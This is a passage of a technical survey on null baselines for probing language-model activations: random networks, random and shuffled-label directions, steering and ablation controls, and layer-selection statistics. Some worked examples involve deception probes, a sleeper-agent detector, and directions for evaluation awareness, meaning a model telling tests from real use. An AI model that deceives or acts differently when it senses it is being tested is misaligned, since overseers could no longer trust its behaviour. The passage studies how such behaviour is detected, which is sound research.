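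To turn this into a test, the paper trains the same probe on the real model and on $B = 100$ randomized copies, then calculates the Monte Carlo p-value as it does for shuffled labels. A layer passes if its score is unusually high compared with the random networks' scores at that layer.

| Task | Model and data | What the null randomizes | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
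| Sentiment | BERT-base, 1,000 IMDb sentences | The whole model | Every layer is better, by a wide margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT-base, 500 sentences | The whole model | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M, place names | The blocks, but not the embeddings | The embeddings are already far better | The last layers are better |

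For sentiment, the probe read the average activation over each text. With random weights, this average is roughly a word count compressed into the 768 entries of a BERT vector, which is apparently enough to match the trained model at this sample size. BERT's layers may still add something for sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random models grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might make it significant.

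The part-of-speech result is easier to accept. A probe can get many tags right just by recognizing words, which it can also do in a random network. Probes on the trained model's middle layers are more accurate than probes on the random network, but this margin is much smaller than their margin over guessing.

The third experiment repeats part of a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models encode where places are. A linear probe predicts latitude and longitude from the average activation over a place's name. Its score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone give an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowers this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers score higher than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores ($Z \approx 25$).

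However, $Z$ doesn't measure the size of the gap. A small gap will produce a large $Z$ if the random networks all score nearly the same. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight.

The falling null also complicates the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. A model whose layers merely preserved the embeddings' 0.45 would beat the random blocks by 0.07 at the last layer. To show that the layers built something, the late score has to exceed 0.45 as well. A researcher could report the smaller of the two gains:

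$$\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - \max\big(S_0,\ \bar S^{\,\text{rand}}_\ell\big)$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the trained model's score at layer $\ell$, $S_0$ is the score of its embeddings, and $\bar S^{\,\text{rand}}_\ell$ is the random networks' average score at that layer. A late layer that scored 0.47 would have a gain of 0.02, not 0.09.

Keeping the embeddings also means that the null includes some of what the model learned in training. The 0.45 reflects what Pythia learned about place names, since the spelling of "Lima" doesn't indicate its latitude. The experiment can therefore show what the blocks add, but it is a poor measure of how much the model learned about geography in training.

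Running 100 random networks requires 100 passes over the data, whereas shuffling labels requires no new passes. For a large model, even the 20 random networks needed for a p-value below 0.05 may take a lot of compute.

### Truth in a randomized Llama

A similar test on truth had a very different result. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used true and false statements about animals, like "The cod is a fish". They randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained four types of probe on the final token's activation at layer 12, using 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing.

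| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Network with hidden layers | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Bao and colleagues used one random network, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. But the gap is so large that more random networks would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The AUROC of 0.58 may well be noise, because the standard deviation under the null would be about 0.08 with 50 held-out statements, half of them true.

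The contrast with the IMDb result probably comes mainly from the labels. A review that contains "dull" is likely to be negative whatever the other words are, but whether "The cod is a fish" is true depends on both "cod" and "fish". As with Leung's negated sentiment, if neither word predicts the label by itself, the probe can't predict the label from a network that only passes words along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a task whose answer is not linearly readable from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

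Other multi-step tasks show the same pattern. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained transformers to follow a chain of links through a permutation and probed them for each intermediate stop. On an untrained model, every probe scored within 0.008 of chance. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

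The choice of which tokens to probe also made a low null more likely in Bao and colleagues' test. The BERT probes used the average of all tokens' activations, so every word contributed directly to their input. The Llama probes used only the last token's activations, where each earlier word contributes only a small part of an average in a random network.

Randomizing the embeddings weakened the null further, because it removed the closeness between similar animals that helps a probe generalize. This can't explain why the results differed from those of the BERT experiments, which also randomized all the weights, but it made the test easier to pass than the one on place names. Keeping Llama's embeddings and randomizing only its blocks would have made the test harder.

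Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of pretraining. Their result shows that the probes used something the model had learned, but this could have been how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true, since a randomized model has learned neither. Their next experiment is also a reason for caution, because probes trained on affirmative statements from Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on the negated versions for only four of six topics. Because they tested the random network at only one layer, the comparison can't show where in the model the separation arises.

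### Exclusive-ors in a reset LLaMA

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that if a model linearly represents two features, it may also represent their exclusive-or, even when it has no obvious use for it. A debate on the forum LessWrong included a test of this claim on a randomized model. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, whose author also co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, began as an attempt to refute the claim and ended in agreement with it.

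The experiment used the statements about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before the rest. The author probed layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. Probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but didn't do both. It is hard to see why a model would need this information.

One explanation is that random nonlinear layers would produce such features by accident. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

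$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

A linear probe that can already read $a$ and $b$ needs only one more activation, one that responds to the product $ab$. Almost any nonlinear function of the two features contains a small $ab$ term.

To test this explanation, the author reset the model by shuffling each weight matrix along its last dimension. Probes on the reset model could still read "Alice" and "not", but they could not read the truth of the statement. Their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 0.75, which a probe can reach even when the two features haven't been combined. The accident therefore doesn't happen automatically in a network of this size and shape. This result also makes it less likely that random blocks alone would have produced the rise in Leung's experiment, although the model and prompts were different.

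One commenter passed artificial inputs through ten random layers with skip connections and found that the exclusive-or became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. This makes sense because the trace of $ab$ has to stand out from everything else in the activation. So whether a random network passes the test depends on how prominent the features are in its input, and a trained model may make some features more prominent than a reset one does.

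Another commenter objected that a randomized model is the wrong comparison, because training might push a model towards general-purpose representations from which a probe can read many functions of the input, including useless ones. The author prefers a similar explanation, that a trained model has many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination of $a$ and $b$, and a probe can add them up. Randomizing the model destroys those features, so this explanation could still be true. The test rules out the architecture as the sole cause, but it can't distinguish a feature the model computes for a purpose from a by-product of other things it learned.

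The reset model also gave some accuracies well below 50%, which made readers suspicious. The author attributes these to the small, balanced dataset. If statements about India are mostly true in the training part, they must be mostly false in the held-out part, so a probe that learns the training pattern gets the held-out statements wrong. The author then reran the test on 10,000 longer and more varied inputs. On these, the reset model's probe did badly at detecting whether the second-to-last word was "true" or "false", even though that word was only one position before the activation the probe used. This supports the suspicion that final-token probes make random networks look weaker than they are.

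### Is a random network a useful opponent?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that passing its test is a low bar. A trained model has learned about spelling, topics, style and which words go together, and any of these could make a deception probe perform better on it than on random networks. Beating the null therefore supports the claim that training produced the gain, but doesn't show whether the probe has found the intended concept.

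Failing to beat the null is also ambiguous. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs drug molecules and found that an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of it on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Yet only the trained network can design good molecules that are possible to synthesize. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what training achieved.

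Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network and compared the result with ELMo's trained second layer. Their comparison shows how two representations can differ even when their scores are equal.

| Linear probe for parts of speech | Accuracy | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

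With a hidden layer in the probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher than ELMo's second layer, 97.1 to 97.0. The control task shows that a probe can identify words less easily from ELMo's second layer, so it must be relying on something else to reach about the same accuracy. Accuracy alone would hide this difference and make it seem that the layer encodes nothing about parts of speech that the embeddings lacked. The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on the task. When Hewitt and Liang asked which word each word depends on grammatically, the untrained network scored 79.9 and ELMo's two layers scored 89.7 and 84.5.

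*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection by changing what the comparison measures. Its part-of-speech result doesn't mean that the early and late layers lack the information, because much of that information is in the tokens and survives random layers. What matters is how much the trained model adds. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models represent who did what to whom, builds this increment into its score:

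$$\text{Emergence} = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

$F$ is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed answers against wrong ones. The three versions are the pretrained model with its blocks frozen, the same model with random blocks, and the model after full training on the task. If they score 0.70, 0.40 and 0.80, the pretrained blocks achieve 75% of the improvement that full training achieves over random blocks. The ratio becomes unstable when the fully trained model scores only slightly higher than the one with random blocks, because the denominator is then close to zero.

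The increment is the right quantity for a claim that training produced a gain, but it can hide information, just as subtracting a text baseline can. For ELMo's second layer, the increment is only 0.3 points, which understates a real difference. Conditional probing with the random network's activations as the baseline can help, and so can retraining the probes on fewer labels. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, cutting the labeled data to 1% widened the gap in best part-of-speech accuracy from 3.2 points to 15.7.

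## Comparing with random directions

Many probing claims concern a single direction in the activations, such as a difference-of-means direction for deception. A random-direction null keeps the trained model, the texts and the labels, but replaces that direction with a random one. It tests whether the two sets of inputs lie so far apart that many directions separate them, which is the explanation MacDiarmid and colleagues gave for their sleeper-agent detector.

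Researchers use random directions for three purposes:

| Purpose | How to draw the random vectors | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring texts | Draw a standard normal number for each activation entry, then divide the vector by its length. Use new vectors at each layer | The AUROC of the texts' projections |
| Measuring how similar two directions are | Draw pairs of vectors in the same way, or fit pairs of directions to unrelated labels on the same texts | The cosine between the two directions |
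| Steering or ablation | Draw a vector in the same way, rescale it to the real vector's length, and apply it at the same layer, tokens and strength | The change in the model's output |

### Why almost any fitted direction wins

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is because the vector's squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

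Suppose the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two class means are 4 apart. Projecting onto a unit vector at angle $\theta$ to the true direction leaves the noise unchanged but shrinks the gap to $4\cos\theta$. With normally distributed noise,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The true direction scores $\Phi(2.83) = 0.998$. A random direction with a cosine of 1/64 scores $\Phi(0.044)$, about 0.52. To reach 0.7, a random direction would need a cosine of 0.185, which is 12 standard deviations from zero.

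A null based on random directions is very easy to beat, even for a direction that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose 80% of positive texts and 20% of negative texts are long, and length shifts the activations by 4 along some direction. A direction fitted to length would score about 0.80 on the concept's labels, far above any random direction. The null is also easier to beat in wider models. With the same gap and noise in BERT's 768 dimensions, a typical random direction would score 0.54.

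The average AUROC over many random directions is even less informative. A vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and their AUROCs add up to 1, so the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5 on any dataset. Even if most directions separated the classes almost perfectly, with AUROCs near 0 or 1, the average would still be about 0.5. A researcher should therefore report the spread of the AUROCs, or their average distance from 0.5.

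### Random directions in an evaluation-awareness study

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an evaluator. They used it to score 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

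Random unit vectors gave an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of all six models, with narrow bands across ten seeds. The narrow bands are good evidence against the idea that almost any direction would separate these prompts. They don't show what the fitted direction detects, which might be the format of the prompts.

The control shows that the separation is specific to the fitted direction, but it doesn't support Heidari and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging the probe's score over all of a prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, which means the direction tended to score real conversations higher than test prompts. An AUROC of 0.3 is as far from the null as 0.7, so the direction clearly responds to some difference between the two sets, but it doesn't behave like a stable representation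 of being tested.

Like a shuffled-label null at chance, this flat null can't show whether a concept emerges at a particular layer.

Random directions were more useful for another question in the same study, whether the probe's score predicts that a model will mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues took the largest rank correlation at any layer, which favors correlations that are high by chance. The highest correlation among random directions exceeded the probe's in four of the six models. The probe did better in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). But beating all ten random directions gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, so even these two results are weak evidence that the score predicts these mentions.

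### Vectors fitted to random examples

Researchers who studied image classifiers had already compared concept directions with a less artificial kind of random vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of, say, striped images from those of random images, and used its weight vector $v$ as the direction for "striped". They then measured how often a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra":

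$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(x)\cdot v > 0\}}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of zebra images, and $\nabla h_k(x)$ is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. A score of 0.5 means the step raises the zebra score as often as it lowers it.

A classifier trained on two arbitrary sets of images also produces a vector, so a vector can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by refitting the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random images as the negative examples. They accepted a concept if a t-test showed that its mean TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's mean score with the mean score of vectors from classifiers trained on pairs of random image sets.

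Both versions test a difference in means, and with enough refits even a tiny difference becomes significant. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. But all 500 vectors use the same striped images, so the refits don't measure how often an unrelated set of images would produce a similar score.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested the method on pairs they expected to be unrelated, such as color concepts and the class "apron". All of these concepts were significant under the t-test. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test that refitted the vector after shuffling the labels of the concept images. The permutation test and their own sensitivity score together gave false-positive rates of 5% for color and 13% for texture, and 0% for both after correction for multiple tests. They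 chose the unrelated pairs by intuition, so some of the "false" positives might be real effects.

Pfau and colleagues explain that the null scores aren't normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates their variance. The TCAV score makes this likely because it counts only signs. If all the zebra images have similar gradients, a random vector will raise the zebra score for nearly all of them or nearly none, so individual random vectors would often score close to 0 or 1 even though the mean score is 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes high variance to counting only signs.

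### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

A direction fitted to shuffled labels is usually a fairer comparison than a random direction. It uses the same texts and fitting procedure as the direction being tested, so it tends to lie along the dimensions in which the activations vary.

For paired examples, *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering experiments, builds such a null by flipping the sign of each pair's activation difference $d_i$ at random:

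$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

*SteerCheck* cautions that the result can still be close to the real direction. In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference $d$, the formula gives $d$ times the average sign. Unless the signs cancel exactly, this is a shorter version of the real direction or its reverse. AUROC doesn't depend on a vector's length, so about half of these "null" directions would score exactly as well as the real one.

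Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose each difference consists of a part shared by all pairs and an equally long part unique to that pair, with all the parts perpendicular. With 16 pairs, the typical cosine between the shuffled and real directions is about 0.7, positive or negative. Well-matched pairs help remove text cues, but they make this null worse because their differences have more in common. A researcher who uses this null should report the cosine between each null direction and the real one.

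A comparison with shuffled labels can't rule out that a direction tracks a nuisance variable, such as length, instead of the concept. One can test this directly by fitting a direction to the suspected nuisance and measuring how well that direction predicts the concept's labels.

### Uneven variance

The arithmetic for random vectors assumed the same variance in every dimension, but in real activations a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. Suppose one of the 4,096 activation entries has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1. A random unit vector gives them all similar weights, but the one large entry supplies about 71% of the projection's variance. If that entry alone separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.9, a typical random direction will score about 0.86 or 0.14.

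Uneven variance also raises the cosines that arise by chance. If a researcher took the difference of means for each of two unrelated random splits of texts from this model, the two directions would have a typical cosine of about 0.5 instead of 0.016.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) computed directions for instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At layer 35, averaged over the response, the two directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against a chance level of 0.011. That chance level, $1/\sqrt{8192}$, assumes equal variance in every direction, so it probably exaggerates how unusual these cosines are. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, so the two directions aren't similar at every token position. Directions for an unrelated contrast, fitted on the same response tokens,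 would give a more realistic chance level.

There are several ways to draw random vectors that reflect uneven variance:

- *SteerCheck* draws them from the subspace spanned by the activations' eight directions of greatest variance.
- *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which measures how much small changes to activations affect the output, takes the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as the activations.
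- The same paper also uses the difference between two real activations.

A spectrum-matched null is useful when a method relies on a covariance matrix. Such a matrix has eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and eigenvalues, which give the variance along each one. The null keeps the eigenvalues and replaces the eigenvectors with random ones:

$$\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Sigma_{\text{fake}} = V\Lambda V^\top$$

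*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used this null to test a method for transferring concept directions between languages. The method rescales each language's space using the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score output words, then finds the rotation that best aligns the two spaces. It is based on the theory that the eigenvectors of this covariance capture something about meaning.

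Across 17 models and four language pairs, the method beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and a version with random eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to spectral regularization, which here means damping the directions with the most variance, whatever they represent. However, the average cosine with the correct direction improved by only 0.0009 with the real method and 0.0010 with the random version.

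Their next finding shows why it matters to compute a null instead of assuming it is zero. They report that concept directions avoid the high-variance eigenvectors in all 17 models, because a score for this is negative in each one. But random directions also have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models for which the paper lists them. On a second measure, which the paper compares with random directions in every model, concepts avoid high-variance directions more than random vectors do in 14 models, about as much in one, and less in two, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B.

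### Random projections to 64 dimensions

A random projection tests something different from a random direction, despite the similar name. In their study of how models assign blame, Yu and colleagues multiplied each activation vector by a random matrix to produce 64 numbers, then trained a new probe on them. They used the same matrix for training and test data.

The new probe can combine the 64 numbers in whatever way best predicts the label. In the example with equal variance and class means 4 apart, projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 64 keeps about 1/64 of the squared distance between the means. The distance therefore shrinks from 4 to about 0.5, and the best probe on the 64 numbers has an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for a single random direction. Keeping more dimensions would raise the score further, and a random square matrix would lose no information.

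A projected score well above 0.5 therefore doesn't indicate leakage or a faulty probe. The gap between the full and projected scores measures how much the probe loses when it has only 64 features, not how much it beats chance. Yu and colleagues describe the control this way and use shuffled labels to estimate chance. The shuffled-label scores stayed near 50%, and the full probes generally beat the projected ones.

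### Steering along random vectors

Random directions are more informative in experiments that change the activations, because any large enough change can affect the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. The control adds a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Luikham steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct away from deception and had another language model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. The random column gives the lowest and highest average ratings among six random directions applied at the same strength.

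| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Random directions | Instructed-deception direction | Spontaneous-deception direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 4.1–10.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 44.7–59.9 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 91.0 | 82.7–92.3 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed, omission | 79.9 | 79.3–81.0 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Both fitted directions fall outside the random range in every row, usually by a wide margin. The margin is smaller for spontaneous fabrication, where ratings were already so low that they had little room to improve. Luikham therefore looked only at the scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated, and counted how many became honest. The instructed direction made 96.55% of them honest and the spontaneous direction 86.2%, which would be 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios. Random directions made 35% honest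 on average.

Without the random control, a reader might compare 86.2% with zero. Luikham selected these scenarios because the model had fabricated in them. Some of those answers were probably borderline, so a small disturbance could reverse them. The average rating across all scenarios barely changed under random steering, which suggests that other answers became more deceptive.

Vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 4.81 without steering, 5.12 to 5.21 with the random vectors, and 7.3 to 8.5 with the fitted directions in the table. A fitted direction might therefore change the ratings partly by disrupting the model, though that is an unlikely explanation for these results because the judge rated the steered answers about as coherent as the unsteered ones. A stricter control would strengthen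 the random vectors until they raised perplexity as much as the fitted directions do.

With only six random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. This matters less here because the gaps in most rows are large, but a study with smaller effects would need more random directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that the standardized effect of steering in its main condition ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which of five random control vectors was used.

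Yu and colleagues compared fitted steering directions with both a random vector and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. For each factor, such as intention, they tested whether steering moved the model's judgments of responsibility or blame in the direction that psychological theory predicts. A fitted direction passed if it did this on significantly more than half of the questions when compared separately with no steering, the random vector and the shuffled-label direction. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, judgment and factor passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer. The significance tests treated questions about the same scenario as independent, so some combinations may have passed too easily.

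### Removing a direction

Ablation removes a direction $v$ of unit length from the activation:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that information about a concept usually survives the removal of the probe's direction. The effect of the removal on performance therefore doesn't establish whether the model needs the concept, although researchers often conclude that the model needs it if performance drops and doesn't if performance is unchanged.

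Jiang trained small models on formal tasks such as parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. In Mamba, a recurrent model, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 on parity. In 58 of the 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

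For example, suppose the activation stores the same value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. Performance collapses if the model uses the first copy, even though the activation still contains $y$, but doesn't change if the model uses the second, even though it depends on $y$.

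On two tasks, parity and composing permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. To remove more of the information, Jiang used an established method that repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction, until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. As a control, Jiang removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the full subspace found by the probes eliminated 78 to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%.

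On the bracket task, the random control changed the interpretation of the result. The procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions and eliminated 93% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, but removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 59%. With 32 dimensions removed, the losses were 83% for the procedure and 4% for random dimensions, a much clearer difference.

Removing a single direction can also have no effect because the activations hardly vary along it. In a pretrained Mamba model on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so removing it changed very little. Jiang therefore also removed random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. This never eliminated more than 0.4% of above-chance accuracy, so when removing a probe's direction did reduce accuracy, the amount of variance removed did not explain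 the drop.

These experiments used small models and formal tasks, and the results varied a lot between training runs. In the larger pretrained models, the procedure often reached its limit while a linear probe could still read some of the information. Even complete removal only prevents linear probes from reading the information, so a model might still use it in a nonlinear form. In one Mamba run on parity, removing 23 directions brought new probes down to chance but did not reduce the model's performance at all.

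The single-direction results are also relevant to claims about where a concept arises. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%). But removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, causing a drop of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In all three pretrained models that Jiang tested on this task, the damage peaked several layers before probe accuracy did.

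## Testing whether the change across layers is real

A probe can beat its null at every layer without improving from one layer to the next, as with Leung's first sentiment probe, which was already perfect on the embeddings. A more common mistake is to treat the first layer with a significant score as the point of transition. Suppose a probe on 100 balanced texts has an AUROC of 0.59 at layer 9 (p = 0.06) and 0.60 at layer 10 (p = 0.04). Only layer 10 is significant at the 0.05 level, but a difference of 0.01 is no evidence of a change between the two layers. Supporting a claim about a transition requires testing the whole curve of scores across layers.

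### Onset, peak and changepoint

"Emerges at layer 12" can mean that the curve first clears its null there (the onset), that it is highest there (the peak), or that it rises most steeply there (the changepoint). In symbols,

$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\ell : S_\ell, \dots, S_{\ell+r-1} > c\}$$

$$\ell_{\text{peak}} = \arg\max_\ell S_\ell, \qquad \ell_{\text{change}} = \arg\max_\ell\,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})$$

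Here $S_\ell$ is the held-out score at layer $\ell$, $c$ is a threshold taken from a null, and $r$ is the number of consecutive layers whose scores must clear $c$.

| Feature | How to generate comparison curves | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Permute the labels and refit the probe at every layer | The first layers that clear the null's highest score at any layer |
| Peak | Resample the texts and recompute the whole curve | The share of resampled curves that peak at each layer |
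| Changepoint | Add the noise from resampled curves to a gradual rise | How often a gradual rise has a jump as large as the observed one |

Each test has to use the same permuted labels or resampled texts at every layer, so that each permutation or resample produces a whole curve. Neighboring layers contain nearly the same activations, so their errors are correlated, and permuting or resampling separately at each layer would destroy that correlation.

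An onset depends on the number of texts as well as on the model, because it is the first layer at which a study of that size could detect the concept. Suppose the true AUROC rises by 0.01 per layer from 0.50 at layer 0. With 100 balanced texts, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058 under the null, so a score is significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level if it is above about 0.595. The true curve reaches that threshold at layer 10. With 10,000 texts, the threshold falls to 0.5095, which the curve reaches at layer 1. Two papers on the same model could therefore report onsets nine layers apart.

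The layer where a probe scores highest is often not well determined. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They probed every second layer, which gave 13 to 17 layers per model. Typically, eight of these had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. Overlap is a crude criterion, because all the layers are scored on the same questions and a paired comparison would be more precise. Even so, a claim that truth peaks at layer 23 and not at layer 19 would be hard to defend.

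The best layer also changed with the wording. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question and answer in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained the probes on the textbook versions. When they chose each model's layer using textbook questions alone, AUROC fell by an average of 0.160 on the other styles. When they chose the best layer separately for each style, it fell by 0.095, though this figure is biased low because they chose those layers on the test questions. The best layer for textbook prose was often a poor choice for the same facts in another style, so the depth of the best layer partly reflects the style of the dataset.

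### Correcting for the choice of layer

If a researcher runs 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level on pure noise, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 32 layers gives $0.05/32 = 0.0015625$. The smallest p-value possible with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching that threshold takes at least 639 shuffles per layer. With five folds, that requires 102,240 probe fits across all layers. A study that used 100 shuffles could not produce a significant result at any layer under this correction, however strong the signal was.

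Bonferroni also overcorrects when the layers are correlated. A shuffle that happens to fit the activations at layer 12 will probably fit those at layer 13 too. If all 32 layers were perfectly correlated, the chance of a false positive would be 5% without any correction. Real layers fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated.

The maximum statistic avoids having to guess where. For each shuffle $b$, the researcher refits the probe at all layers and keeps only the highest score:

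$$M_b = \max_\ell S_\ell^{(b)}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge S_\ell\}}{B+1}$$

This correction compares each layer's real score with the best score that the same search would find in noise. $M_b$ tends to be lower when the layers are more correlated, because there is less to gain from searching them. With this correction, 100 shuffles can be enough for a significant result. The 95th percentile of the $M_b$ values can serve as the threshold $c$ for an onset. If some layers have noisier null scores than others, the researcher should first divide each score's distance from the null mean by that layer's null standard deviation. Otherwise the noisiest layer will determine the threshold for all of them.

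In the medical study, choosing the best layer raised the AUROC by about 0.07 even with no signal present. Mishra and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled textbook labels and tested them on all four styles. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At the shuffled probe's best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and style, it ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 and averaged 0.557.

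With real labels, the best-layer scores were 0.71 to 0.77. The lowest of these is 0.22 above the average null score of 0.488 and 0.09 above 0.622, the highest of the 16 best-layer null scores. The second comparison is stricter than necessary because 0.622 is the maximum across models and styles as well as layers. A fair test would compare each combination of model and style with many best-layer null scores of its own, but the paper gives only one for each. The truth probes would probably pass this test, but a probe with a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 probably would not, even though it is 0.11 above the average null score.

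Mishra and colleagues conclude from the permutation result that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure. The permutation can't show this, because shuffling labels also removes their correlation with confounds such as length. In the study's rewritten texts, correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that used only the word count had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77.

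### Testing the largest jump

Shuffled labels are the wrong null for a changepoint. They remove the signal entirely and produce flat curves, so any curve that climbs has an advantage over them. Beating that null shows that the score rises, but an abrupt change has to beat a gradual one:

1. Compute the real curve and record its largest jump, $J_{\text{obs}} = \max_\ell (S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})$.
2. Fit a gradual curve $g_\ell$ to the scores, such as a straight line, choosing its form before looking at the data.
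3. Resample the texts with replacement, refit the probe at every layer, and compute a new curve. Keep all copies of a text on the same side of the train-test split.
4. Subtract the average resampled curve from the new one, which leaves a curve of noise, $e_\ell^{(b)}$.
5. Add the noise to the gradual curve and record the largest jump in $g_\ell + e_\ell^{(b)}$ as $J_b$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 $B$ times and calculate the p-value as before, from the share of $J_b$ values that are at least $J_{\text{obs}}$.

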